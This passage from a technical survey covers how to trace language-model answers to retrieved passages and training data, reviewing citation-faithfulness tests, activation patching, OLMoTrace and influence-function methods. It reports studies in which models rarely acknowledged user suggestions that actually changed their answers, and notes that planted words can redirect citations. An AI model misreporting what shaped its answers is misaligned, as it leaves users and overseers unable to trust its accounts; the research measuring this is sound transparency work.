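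One problem with the entropy score is that it measures whether the model could have answered without the passages, not whether it did. To separate the two, Abbas and colleagues divided Qwen2.5-7B's claims by whether the model could produce the value with no passages. It could for 220 claims, but for 191 of them it followed the edited passages and used the new value instead of the one it knew. Across the 220 claims, the AUROC was 0.651, compared with 0.776 over all the claims. A detector would be most useful for these 220, because the model could have drawn on either its own knowledge or the passages.

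In practice, the detector also raises too many false alarms. If missing a claim the model made from memory is *c* times as bad as wrongly flagging a sound citation, flagging is worthwhile only when the share of flags that are correct exceeds 1/(1 + *c*). When the two errors are equally bad, more than half of the flags must be correct, but the best result for any model was 45%. When a missed claim was counted as three times as bad, flagging reduced the weighted error total for Qwen2.5-14B by 32%, but it didn't help at all for half of the models. In these tests, the detector was given the value to examine. When it had to check every number in an answer from Qwen2.5-7B, its AUROC fell from 0.760 to 0.668.

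Scores calculated only with the passages present were close to useless on five of the six models. Abbas and colleagues conclude that the useful information comes from how the model would have answered without the passages. They examined only the probabilities that a model assigns to tokens. The classifier built by Brink and colleagues suggests that a model's internal numbers may be more informative.

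### How one model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to find out what makes it write a citation marker. They used activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another to see which of them change the output.

The researchers used pairs of prompts. In one pair, for example, both prompts asked for the capital of Uganda and began the answer with "The capital of Uganda is". The document in one prompt said that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, and the document in the other stated an unrelated fact of the same form. The researchers instructed the model to cite the document if it was relevant and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation. They chose pairs where, after giving its answer, the model was clearly more likely to open a citation than to end the sentence if the document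 was relevant, and clearly more likely to end the sentence if it was not.

They measured this preference by subtracting the model's raw score for a full stop from its score for an opening bracket. After copying a value from one run into the other, they calculated

$$\text{effect} = \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{irrelevant}}}{d_{\text{relevant}} - d_{\text{irrelevant}}}$$

where *d* is the difference between the two raw scores. Suppose *d* is 4 in the relevant run and −4 in the irrelevant one. If copying one component's output from the relevant run raises *d* from −4 to 0, the effect is 0.5, meaning that the component restored half of the preference for citing.

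The process seems to start when an early part of the network adds information to the numbers that represent "Uganda" in the document. The model then passes this information to "Uganda" in the question. Copying the internal values for "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other was enough to restore or prevent the citation, even though the question has the same words in both runs. Van Dort and Heuss interpret these values as a marker that the document mentions the subject of the question.

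Many attention heads and other components in the middle layers then add to the effect, and later layers raise the score of the opening bracket. Disrupting one attention head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the preference for citing, but restoring any single head usually brought back only 10% to 30%, so citing seems to depend on several signals at once.

Van Dort and Heuss found that the model's internal representation of the answer was not one of the strongest influences on whether it cited a document. They had expected it to be if citing the document depended on using it. They suggest that citation may come from a process that runs alongside answering and relies on shallow cues, such as a matching name. This would help explain why planting a few words can change which document a model cites.

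To check that they had found the right components, they made their outputs stronger or weaker:

- Multiplying the outputs of components that promote citing by 1.2 restored more than 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on the answers.
- Multiplying the outputs of components needed for citing by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 unwanted citations.
- On 6,808 questions from HotpotQA, which require several documents, strengthening the same components raised the share of answers citing exactly the right documents from 0.1% to 2.4%.

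This is good evidence that the components affect whether the model cites, but weaker evidence that they can make citations more faithful. Across all the single-fact questions, strengthening the components produced more correct citations when the document was relevant, but also slightly more unwanted ones when it was not. This would be expected if the components control how readily the model cites in general. On HotpotQA, the relative gain was large, but the model still failed on more than 97% of the questions.

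The evidence for name matching also has a design weakness. The relevant documents contained both the name in the question and the answer, while randomly chosen irrelevant ones would usually contain neither. Almost any process that recognises relevance would start by detecting the shared name, even one that then used the rest of the document. A better comparison would include documents that mention Uganda but not its capital. If the model cited these as often as documents that mention both, that would be strong evidence that it only matches names.

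The study covers one model, and most of the patching used a single sentence pattern with one document. Van Dort and Heuss also did not trace how the model produced the answer, so they cannot show that answering and citing rely on separate processes. Models trained specifically to cite, such as Command R+, may work differently.

### Testing use directly

A more direct test would trace the answer and the citation in the same run. In the Moon example, a researcher could write a second prompt that changes only the figure in passage A, then copy the model's internal values for that figure into the original run just before the model writes the diameter. If the answer shifts towards the new figure, the model used A. The researcher could do the same for B and compare the results with the citation. If A and B contain the same information, the researcher would also have to change both together.

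Some evidence suggests that activation patching would give different results from editing the text. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) compares the two methods on the same examples, but for written reasoning steps rather than citations. In every condition tested, text edits overstated how much the answer depended on the written steps, and the gap was largest on the easiest items. One difference between the methods is that a model can detect an edit in its prompt and respond to it. If text edits have the same bias when applied to citations, value substitution overstates how much models rely on retrieved passages. The comparison used small Qwen3 models on simple lookup tasks, so the result is only a reason for caution.

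Activation patching requires access to a model's internal values, which outside researchers do not have for the largest commercial models. Studies of those models often measure instead how well the cited text supports the answer. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) calls this measure "citation faithfulness" and reports a score of only 0.417 for GPT-5.5 on scientific questions. It concludes that such models answered mostly from their trained knowledge, but the score would also be low if the model had used one paper and cited another, or had misread the paper it cited.

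In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test for current commercial models, removing information from the prompt and asking again. They gave eleven models questions with a user's suggested answer, and told each model to end by naming any information its answer depended on. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when the suggestion was present, but at most once in four tries when it was removed.

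Claude Opus 5.5 acknowledged an influential suggestion in 10% of cases, and GPT-6.1-sol in 17%. GPT-5.5 did so in 55%, but it also credited 23% of the suggestions that had made no difference. All the models did poorly when accuracy on influential and non-influential suggestions was averaged, with none scoring above 0.66, where guessing scores 0.50. However, suggestions rarely changed the strongest models' answers. The 10% for Claude Opus 5.5 comes from 126 cases out of 1,708 questions, each asked with both a correct and a wrong suggestion.

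Zhou and colleagues also found that training can help. They had open models answer questions with and without a piece of information, then trained them to name the information only when removing it had changed the answer. When the information was a user's suggestion, this raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy from 0.49 to 0.86. When they instead trained the model to acknowledge the influence in its reasoning, accuracy reached 0.74 in the reasoning but stayed at 0.50 in the statement shown to the user.

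A user's suggestion differs from a retrieved passage, and naming the only suggestion in a prompt is easier than choosing the right source from five. Zhou and colleagues tested passages, but only on open models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of the largest closed models' citations. Researchers could use value substitution on many of these models, because they can supply the passages, edit them and ask again without seeing the model's internals. It would be harder with a product like AI Overviews, where outsiders cannot edit the pages the system retrieves. More capable models may also recognise the edits more often, as Qwen2.5-14B did.

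## Finding an answer's wording or content in the training data

When a model answers from memory, the documents it learned the answer from are in its training data. The simplest way to look for them is to search that data for the answer's exact words or for documents that mean the same thing. A basic search of either kind doesn't use the model, so it would return the same documents if a person had written the answer.

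### How OLMoTrace works

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, publishes its Olmo language models together with their full training data. In April 2025 it released OLMoTrace, a tool that highlights the parts of an Olmo answer that appear word for word in that data and lists documents containing them. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) report in *OLMOTRACE* that, for OLMo 2 32B Instruct, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens from every stage of training.

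Reading all that text for every answer would take far too long, so OLMoTrace uses an index called a suffix array. The index lists every position in the collection, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there, so all the places where "Moon is" occurs are next to one another. To find a phrase, OLMoTrace checks the middle of the list, keeps the half where the phrase would be, and repeats. About 40 steps are enough to search trillions of tokens.

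The sorted order also makes it easy to find the longest match. Suppose an answer contains "Moon is 3,475 kilometers wide today", and the index has these neighbouring entries:

- Moon is 3,475 kilometers across at…
- Moon is 3,475 kilometers wide and…
- Moon is bright tonight…

The phrase from the answer would belong between the second and third entries. The entry that shares the most opening words with it must be one of those two, and here it is the second, which matches as far as "wide". One lookup for each starting point in the answer is therefore enough to find the longest match. The tool then works as follows:

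1. It collects the longest matching stretches, called maximal spans. It drops any span that lies inside a longer one, runs past the end of a sentence or line, or cuts a word in half.
2. It keeps the spans that are long and contain rare tokens. The number it keeps is 5% of the number of tokens in the answer.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each span, choosing ten at random if there are more.
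4. It merges overlapping spans, and merges extracts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, by how well they match the question and answer together.

To choose spans in the second step, OLMoTrace multiplies together the frequencies of the span's tokens in the training data:

$$p(\text{span}) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} p(w_i)$$

The tool multiplies the frequencies of a span's tokens in the data and keeps the spans with the lowest products. Six tokens that each make up 1% of the data give 10⁻¹², while four tokens that each make up 0.001% give 10⁻²⁰, so the tool would select the shorter span. When Liu and colleagues selected spans by length instead, the share of first-ranked documents that were relevant fell from 64% to 57%.

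In a test on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, finding the spans and retrieving the documents took 4.46 seconds on average. GPT-4o rated the documents' relevance from 0 to 3. The first document listed averaged 1.82, and the first five averaged 1.50. These scores may be slightly too high because the researchers had also used GPT-4o's ratings to tune the tool. GPT-4o's ratings of an earlier version mostly agreed with a human expert's (a rank correlation of 0.73).

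Relevance here means being on topic, so a page that wrongly gives the Moon's diameter as 5,000 kilometers could score 3. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the answer, or as evidence or citations for it. They do assume, as a rule of thumb, that training documents with matching text probably influenced the answer. They rely on this assumption because influence functions, which estimate a document's effect more directly, require too much computation at this scale.

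### When the wording changes

A search for exact words can miss a source if the text has changed even slightly. For example, a model can reproduce a piece of code but rename its variables to suit the user. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) took fragments from a public code collection, replaced some frequently used words with random strings, and tried to find the original among 100,000 pieces of code.

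One paper compares OLMoTrace's method with its own two-stage search. The first stage uses a trained model to pick the 100 pieces of code most similar to a given fragment. The second compares "fingerprints", short codes computed from overlapping five-character strings. Renaming a variable changes only the fingerprints of strings that include it, so most of the others still match.

The scores below are mean reciprocal ranks, which are averages over searches. Each search scores 100% if the original comes first, 50% if second, 33% if third, and so on.

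| Fragment length | OLMoTrace's method | Two-stage search |
|---|---|---|
| 7 tokens | 26.1% | 10.5% |
| 30 tokens | 39.2% | 68.9% |
| 60 tokens | 44.3% | 89.6% |
| 480 tokens | 67.3% | 99.3% |

Exact matching did better on the shortest fragments, which rarely contained a renamed word. In longer fragments, each renamed word splits a long match into short ones that also occur in many other files.

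The comparison may exaggerate the gap, because the two-stage scores seem to come from a mixture of renamed and unchanged fragments, whereas Gurioli and colleagues describe the OLMoTrace test as using renamed ones. But raising the chance of replacing each eligible word from 10% to 60% lowered the two-stage search's average score only from 72.6% to 68.6%, so the mixture is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

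This test measures how well the tools search, not how often models copy, because no model wrote the fragments. Gurioli and colleagues also say that finding similar code does not show that the model memorized it.

### Searching by meaning

Ordinary prose can change much more than code with renamed variables. "The Moon measures 3,475 km from side to side" has the same meaning as the answer in the Moon example but hardly any of the same wording. To find such sentences, a semantic search uses a model to compute an embedding for each whole text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It usually compares two embeddings *a* and *b* by the cosine of the angle between them:

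$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The weakness of this method is that a page can be very similar to an answer without supporting it. If the answer gives the Moon's diameter, an article about the Moon's size that leaves out the diameter may rank above a long page on space travel that mentions it once.

To test search methods on this problem, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about people, places and things that don't exist. They trained nine open models, with 1 to 8 billion weights, on the articles and on altered versions of them. They then asked the trained models questions about the articles, and each search method ranked documents by how likely they were to support the response.

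Some of the altered versions were paraphrases, which counted as correct sources. Others were "anti-documents", which kept an article's subject, style and much of its wording but removed or changed the facts needed for the answer. These counted as wrong, so a method that matched only the topic would do badly. The researchers also disguised some questions, for example by surrounding them with irrelevant text or asking them indirectly.

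The measure was Recall@10, the percentage of responses for which at least one correct source was among the first ten documents. These are the averages over the nine models:

| Question | Best standard search | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked plainly | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Words replaced by unrelated ones | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
| Set in a role-play | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
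| Asked indirectly | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 42.3 | 52.2 |

Li and colleagues trained ScoringModel, a small network, to score a response high when paired with its source and low when paired with other documents, including anti-documents. They tested it on articles left out of its own training. SteerFuse, which needs no such training, combines ordinary semantic search with a comparison between the answer and the target model's internal activations as it processes each document.

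The figure of 37.3 is for the best of eleven standard methods, chosen separately for each model and type of question. In an abstract on Microsoft's website, Li and colleagues compare ScoringModel with seven methods and give 35.0 for the best of them. ScoringModel's average is 52.2 in both versions, which is a large improvement, but the first ten documents still contained no correct source for almost half of the responses. The search also covered only the invented articles and their variants, a tiny collection compared with the billions of documents used to train a full model.

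The test also treats the article a question was written about, along with its paraphrases, as the source of the answer, and doesn't check whether the model would have answered differently without them. The models' training text seems to have included the anti-documents too. If a model repeated a false fact from one of these, a method that correctly identified the anti-document would get no credit.

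Li and colleagues warn that a high rank is "not a definitive causal claim about model training or generation". They present their methods as a way to give a human auditor a short list of documents to read.

### From a match to a cause

A match between an answer and a training document is better evidence that the document caused the answer if the model probably would not have written the same thing without it. The same is true of a cited passage. Three cases show how much this matters.

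Finding a common phrase in one training document is almost no evidence that this document influenced the answer, because the model could have learned the phrase from many others. In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, Willison (2025) asked a newer Olmo model to write a conference biography of him. It falsely claimed that he had co-founded the company Cohere and worked at Anthropic. OLMoTrace matched phrases such as "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in", which it found in a document about someone else, and none of the documents that Willison saw had anything to do with him. The ten pages that OLMoTrace might display for "3,475 kilometers" are individually just as weak as evidence, although all the pages with that figure may together have taught it to the model.

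A long, unusual passage is very different. Suppose that a model writes 50 tokens of distinctive prose that match a training document word for word. Even if a model that had never seen the passage could guess each next token with a probability of one half, its chance of producing the whole passage would be

$$0.5^{50} \approx 9 \times 10^{-16}$$

Coincidence is not a serious explanation here. Unless the passage was in the prompt, the model almost certainly memorized it from the training data.

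The passage must be hard to predict as well as long. In Ai2's *Going beyond open data* (2025), one example is a line from an Olmo model's solution to a problem from a mathematics competition:

$$\binom{10}{4} = \frac{10!}{4!\,(10-4)!} = 210$$

The whole line of the calculation appears several times in the training data, and Ai2 suggests that the model could easily have memorized it. But a model that had learned the general formula would write the same line, because nearly every symbol follows from the ones before. OLMoTrace's measure of rarity doesn't account for this, since it multiplies the tokens' frequencies as if they were independent. A better test of whether the model memorized the line would be to give it a similar calculation that doesn't appear in the data.

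A match is strong evidence of memorization when the passage is long, was not in the prompt, and would be hard to write without having seen it. Researchers could check the last condition by measuring the probability that a similar model trained without the passage assigns to it.

Even then, the match may not identify a single document. Gurioli and colleagues cite work by Carlini and colleagues showing that models memorize more when they are larger, when a passage occurs many times in the data, and when the prompt contains more of the text before it. The passages a model is most likely to memorize therefore often have many copies, so the match shows that the model learned the passage but not which copies it learned from.

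The training data may also state a fact in different words from the answer. A semantic search might find a page that gives the Moon's radius as 1,737.5 kilometers. That page supports the answer, but its search rank doesn't measure how much the model learned from it. Invented facts are easier to trace. If a model correctly answers an obscure question about one of the fictional places in DataDignity, it probably learned the answer from the article about that place or one of the article's variants, because nobody else had written about the place.

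The same reasoning applies to a real fact that only one document states, but it is hard to show that no other document states it. A suffix array can count every exact occurrence of a phrase, but a semantic search only ranks documents by similarity, with no clear point after which none of them states the fact. Gurioli and colleagues doubt that one can even define a single source for heavily rewritten code, since the model may have generalised from many examples.

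A distinctive mistake can help trace an answer to its source, much as a misprint in a retrieved passage does. Ai2 noticed that its 13-billion-weight Olmo model claimed to have knowledge up to August 2023, although its main training data ended in December 2022. OLMoTrace found the same claim in examples used in a later stage of training. This is fairly good evidence that the model learned the claim from those examples, because the claim was false for this model and the main training data ended too early to present August 2023 as a recent date. Ai2 removed statements about knowledge cut-offs from the later training data of its 32-billion-weight model. It didn't report whether that model stopped making the claim, which would have been a more direct test.

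### Who can search the data

Outsiders can run these searches only if the developer releases the training data, and few do. Many companies publish a model's weights but not its data, and the developers of the leading commercial models publish neither. The main exception is Ai2's Olmo series. Ai2 announced a new generation in *Olmo 3* in November 2025 and released an update, Olmo 3.1, that December. Users can trace Olmo 3's answers with OLMoTrace on Ai2's website. Willison names two other projects with open training data, Stanford's Marin and the Swiss model Apertus. For code, Gurioli and colleagues used part of The Stack v2, the public collection used to train StarCoder2. The collection includes each file's origin and licence, so a search can lead to the original authors.

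Some open training data was written by other models, so tracing an answer to it doesn't always lead to a human author. argmin's *Open and Shut* points out that Ai2 used Qwen to write some of Olmo's mathematical training text and included reasoning written by GPT-4. If an Olmo answer matches one of these texts, it can't be traced any further, because neither Qwen nor GPT-4 has open training data.

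People can search the web for the wording of a closed model's answer, but a page that is online today may never have been in the training data. Gurioli and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but people can't search that summary for an answer's wording.

Researchers have also tried to infer from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on a particular text. According to *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*, existing methods usually judge each text separately and don't control the error rate for the texts they flag, so their results are not statistically reliable evidence. The paper proposes a method that limits the share of false identifications by comparing the texts with others that the model is known not to have been trained on. Even a reliable result would show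 only that the model was trained on the text, not that the text affected a given answer.

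## Estimating what a training document contributed to an answer

To measure what a training document contributed to an answer, one would train the model again without that document and compare the two models on the same question. Researchers call this leave-one-out retraining. Let *f* be the model's loss on the answer, meaning the prediction error that training tries to reduce. If *q* is the question with its answer, *D* the training data and *θ*\*(*D*) the weights that training on *D* produces, the effect of removing document *d* is

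$$\Delta_d = f\bigl(q, \theta^*(D \setminus \{d\})\bigr) - f\bigl(q, \theta^*(D)\bigr)$$

A positive value means that the model predicts the answer less well without the document, so the document helped.

Scoring every document that OLMoTrace searches would take 3.2 billion extra training runs, and a page would still score close to zero for any fact that many other pages repeat. Shapley values would divide the credit among those pages, but they require a training run for every possible subset of the data, which is infeasible even for tiny datasets (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026, *Bergson*).

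Researchers therefore estimate the effect without retraining. The best-known tool is the influence function, a method from 1970s statistics that Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017.

### Deriving the influence function

Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, start from the assumption that training finds the weights *θ*\* with the lowest average loss over the *N* documents:

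$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(z_i, \theta)$$

where *L*(*z*ᵢ, *θ*) is the loss on document *z*ᵢ. At the lowest point, the gradient of *J* is zero.

Now let document *d* count 1 + *ε* times instead of once, so that *ε* = −1 removes it. Training then minimises *J*(*θ*) + (*ε*/*N*) *L*(*d*, *θ*), and the best weights move by some amount Δ*θ*. The gradient must be zero at the new lowest point too. For a small move, the gradient of *J* changes by *H*Δ*θ*, where *H* is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. This gives

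$$H\,\Delta\theta + \frac{\varepsilon}{N}\,\nabla L(d, \theta^*) \approx 0$$

Solving for Δ*θ* and setting *ε* = −1 gives the estimated shift in the weights when the document is removed:

$$\Delta\theta \approx \frac{1}{N}\, H^{-1}\,\nabla L(d, \theta^*)$$

Multiplying this shift by the gradient of *f* turns it into a change in the loss on the answer:

$$\Delta_d \approx \frac{1}{N}\;\nabla f(q, \theta^*)^{\top}\; H^{-1}\; \nabla L(d, \theta^*)$$

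The rightmost factor, the document gradient, describes how the document pushes on the weights. The inverse Hessian converts that push into the change in the weights when the document is removed. This change is small where the loss curves sharply, because the other documents hold the weights in place. The query gradient describes how the change affects the answer. Some papers have the opposite sign because Koh and Liang measured the effect of giving a document more weight instead of removing it, as Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence*.

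### A model with one parameter

Suppose the training data are the numbers 2, 4 and 9, and the loss on a number *z* is ½(*z* − *θ*)². The best *θ* is the mean, 5. Removing 9 lowers the mean to 3, so *θ* changes by −2.

For the estimate, the gradient for the number 9 is *θ* − 9 = −4, and the Hessian is 1. The influence function gives

$$\Delta\theta \approx \frac{5 - 9}{3} = -1.33$$

The estimate is too small because it uses the slope at the start of the removal. When 9 counts 1 + *ε* times, the mean changes at a rate of 12/(3 + *ε*)². That rate rises from 1.33 when 9 counts fully to 3 when it is completely removed, because the mean is then taken over less data.

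Removing a number *d* from *N* numbers with mean *θ* changes the mean by (*θ* − *d*)/(*N* − 1). The estimated change is (*θ* − *d*)/*N*, which is two-thirds of the true change when *N* is 3 and 99.9% of it when *N* is 1,000.

The estimate for an answer has another source of error. If the query is the number 6, removing 9 raises the query's loss by 4, from 0.5 to 4.5. The formula predicts an increase of only 1.33, partly because it also treats the loss as a straight line. This error also shrinks with more data, because each removal then moves the parameter less.

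### What changes in a neural network

Unlike a mean, which has one best value that can be calculated exactly, a network has many sets of weights with similarly low loss, and developers usually stop training before reaching a minimum. The loss may then be flat or curve downwards in some directions, in which case the formula no longer works. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small constant *λ* to the curvature in every direction. Many methods also replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton Hessian, a related table whose curvature is never negative for the usual losses.

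The other obstacle is size. For a model with a billion weights, the Hessian has 10¹⁸ entries. A single document's gradient has a billion numbers, which take up about 2 gigabytes at two bytes each, so storing a gradient for every document in a large collection is infeasible.

### Cheaper approximations

The simplest approximation is gradient similarity, which leaves out the Hessian and compares the two gradients directly. It therefore ignores curvature, or how sharply the loss on the other documents rises as the weights move. Suppose a document's gradient is equally large in two directions, with curvatures of 100 and 1. Removing the document would move the weights 100 times as far in the second direction, but gradient similarity treats both alike. *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) still uses gradient similarity because estimates of the inverse Hessian can be unstable. It compares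 only the directions of the gradients, so that documents with very large gradients do not dominate.

*TRAK* (2023) compresses the gradients instead. It takes one or more trained models, computes the gradients, multiplies each by a random matrix to shorten it to *k* numbers, and combines the results. As *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) sets out the formula, the score for a document is

$$\tau(q,d) = \phi(q)^{\top}\,(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\,\phi(d)\; Q_d$$

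where *φ* is a compressed gradient, *Φ* stacks those of all the training documents, and *Q*_d is a factor that is larger when the model still predicts the document badly. The table to invert is now only *k* by *k*. Random compression roughly preserves how similar two gradients are, but it loses detail. In one experiment in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), the top-ranked training example matched that of the uncompressed calculation 68% of the time with *k* = 1,350, and only 26% with *k* = 450.

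EK-FAC keeps the full gradients and simplifies the Hessian. It ignores interactions between layers and approximates each layer's curvature with two small tables, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces 10¹² entries with 2 million, but loses some detail within the layer. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied this method to language models with up to 52 billion weights. The largest models in earlier work were vision models with 300 million.

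TrackStar (Chang et al., 2025) is designed for very large collections. It compresses the gradients layer by layer and estimates curvature from how the compressed gradients vary together. It also rescales every gradient to the same length, so the size of a document's gradient no longer affects its score. Because developers can store the compressed gradients and reuse them, TrackStar is practical when there are many questions to answer.

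### Following the training run

All these methods look only at the finished model, so they cannot take account of when it saw a document. The three numbers show why this matters. Suppose that training starts with *θ* = 0 and moves halfway towards each number in turn:

| Order | Final *θ* | Final *θ* if training skips 9 | True change | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 9 | 5.75 | 2.5 | −3.25 | −1.08 |
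| 9, 2, 4 | 3.625 | 2.5 | −1.125 | −1.79 |

The number 9 matters more when it comes last, because no later steps overwrite its effect. The influence estimate is wrongly lower when 9 comes last. It assumes that training has reached the mean, so a larger remaining distance from 9 produces a higher estimate.

Unrolled differentiation avoids the assumption by treating the whole training run as one calculation. It works backwards from the final weights to find how they would have changed if the document had counted slightly less at the step where it appeared. In the example with three numbers, this gives the true change in both cases. For a large network, the obvious way to do this requires saving the weights from every step.

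SOURCE, a method Bae and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses only a few saved checkpoints, six in their experiments. It divides training into segments and assumes that the typical gradients and the curvature stay constant within each one. As a result, it can't account for exactly where in a segment a document appeared, but it can distinguish early training from late training, or one training stage from the next.

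*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the derivative through training exactly, by saving some training states and recomputing the rest. It still uses a straight-line prediction for the effect of removing a document, but it does not approximate the Hessian. The method works only if training responds smoothly to small changes in the data. Many standard training procedures do not, though developers can often adjust them so that they do. MAGIC also has to go back through the whole training run for each query, so it requires access to that run. People who have only a model's final weights can use it to study their own further training of the model, but not the original training.

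### Avoiding the inverse Hessian

In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) replace the inverse Hessian with sampling. They draw many slightly different sets of weights around the trained ones, favouring those with low training loss, and measure whether the loss on the document and the loss on the answer rise and fall together. This covariance is defined even when the Hessian has no inverse.

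In the example with three numbers, suppose the sampled values of *θ* follow a bell curve around 5 with a variance of ⅓. The covariance between the losses on 9 and 6 is then 1.39, close to the 1.33 from the influence function. For networks, the result depends on how widely the samples spread and how the program draws them, and it is not yet clear how to choose these settings. Kreer and colleagues also list scale as a limitation, since the method has so far reached only models of about 3 billion weights and 50 million tokens of data.

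Another approach estimates how the loss on each training document would change if the model had also trained on the answer. The Hessian is symmetric, so the influence formula gives the same value when the document and the answer swap places. Small training steps on the answer should therefore change a document's loss by roughly the amount that the document influenced the answer.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, do this in both directions. They make one copy of the model and train it for ten steps to make the answer more likely, and train another for ten steps to make it less likely. A document's score is the size of the difference between its losses under the two copies:

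$$I(d; q) = \bigl|\,L(d, \theta_{-}) - L(d, \theta_{+})\,\bigr|$$

The ranking step needs only two passes through the training data to compute losses, not a gradient for each document. But the score measures only the size of a document's effect, not its direction, so a document that made the answer less likely can rank as high as one that made it more likely.

Berdoz and colleagues tested the method on small GPT-2-style models, one of them trained on 2 million tokens of literature. For four generated sentences, they removed the 20, 50 or 100 pieces of training text that the method ranked highest and retrained the model from scratch. The loss on the sentences rose more than when they removed the pieces TrackStar ranked highest. This supports the method, but four sentences and a tiny training set provide little evidence about large models.

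### How closely the estimates match retraining

Removing a single document usually changes a model too little to measure reliably, so most tests remove many at once. Researchers retrain the model on random subsets of the data, add up the attribution scores of the documents in each subset, and measure how well the totals predict the order of the retrained models' losses. This rank correlation is called the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Cohen-Wang and colleagues used the same measure for passages in a prompt.

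| Model | Method | LDS | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text | MAGIC | 0.98 | Quirke and colleagues |
| Same | SOURCE | 0.39 | Quirke and colleagues |
| Same | EK-FAC | 0.26 | Quirke and colleagues |
| Same | TrackStar | 0.18 | Quirke and colleagues |
| Gemma-2B, fine-tuned to follow instructions | MAGIC | 0.97 | Ilyas and Engstrom |
| Pythia-14M, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text | Bayesian influence | 0.11 | *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) |

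Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller dataset. The GPT-2 results come from 400 retrained models and 50 test passages. On Gemma-2B, which has about 2 billion weights, the earlier methods that Ilyas and Engstrom tested did no better than guessing. The Bayesian result of 0.11 is the best the researchers found after trying many settings, and they blame the sampling rather than the underlying idea.

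A rank correlation of 0.26 is low. Squaring it suggests that the EK-FAC scores accounted for about 7% of the variation in the ranks. Yet EK-FAC and TrackStar are the methods researchers can most easily apply to a large model's original training, where a model gets most of its knowledge. MAGIC's excellent results come from fine-tuning, and in Ilyas and Engstrom's tests each retraining omitted only a random 1% of the data.

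LDS also checks only whether the individual scores add up correctly. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example with four groups of training documents, in which the model needs at least one of groups 1 and 2, and at least one of groups 3 and 4. For instance, groups 1 and 2 might both give the Moon's radius, while groups 3 and 4 both explain that a diameter is twice a radius. Leave-one-out fails here as it does with redundant passages in a prompt. All four scores are zero because the model can still answer without any one group, so their sum cannot predict that the model will fail if groups 1 and 2 are both removed.

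### What the formula approximates in a network

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, examined why the estimates differ so much from retraining. They divided the difference into five parts:

- Retraining starts from the original random weights, but the formula describes small changes around the trained weights.
- Damping keeps the estimated weights close to the trained ones.
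- Training had not finished, so further training changes the model even if no document is removed.
- The formula replaces a curve with a straight line.
- The program only approximates the calculation with the inverse Hessian.

The first three accounted for most of the difference in every network they tested, including a small two-layer language model. Bae and colleagues regard these three as changes to the question rather than errors in the answer. They define the question that the formula does answer with the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF):

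$$\arg\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i(\theta, \theta^s) \;-\; \varepsilon L(d, \theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \theta - \theta^s \rVert^2$$

Here *θ*ˢ denotes the trained weights, and *D*ᵢ measures how far the model's output on training example *i* has moved from its original output. The PBRF therefore describes a model adjusted to do worse on one document while keeping its other predictions and its weights nearly the same.

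For five image networks trained on handwritten digits, the estimated changes in loss had correlations of −0.55 to 0.45 with the changes from retraining, and 0.81 to 0.99 with those from the PBRF. Rank correlations with the PBRF were lower for some networks, down to 0.52, and each comparison used only 20 removed examples.

Later papers, such as *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), have adopted the PBRF as a reference. It is a good way to check whether a program computes the formula properly, but whether it is the right reference depends on what the user wants to know. A developer looking for mislabelled training examples may only need to know which ones the current model is sensitive to, and Bae and colleagues found that the PBRF works for this. But a close match with the PBRF does not establish an author's claim that the model could not have answered without her book, because that claim is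 about a model trained without the book.

### Sensitivity to random seeds

Two models trained on the same data can still differ, because the starting weights and the order of the documents are random. Developers control these choices with a number called the seed. If changing the seed alters the answer more than removing a document does, retraining once without the document gives little evidence of its effect.

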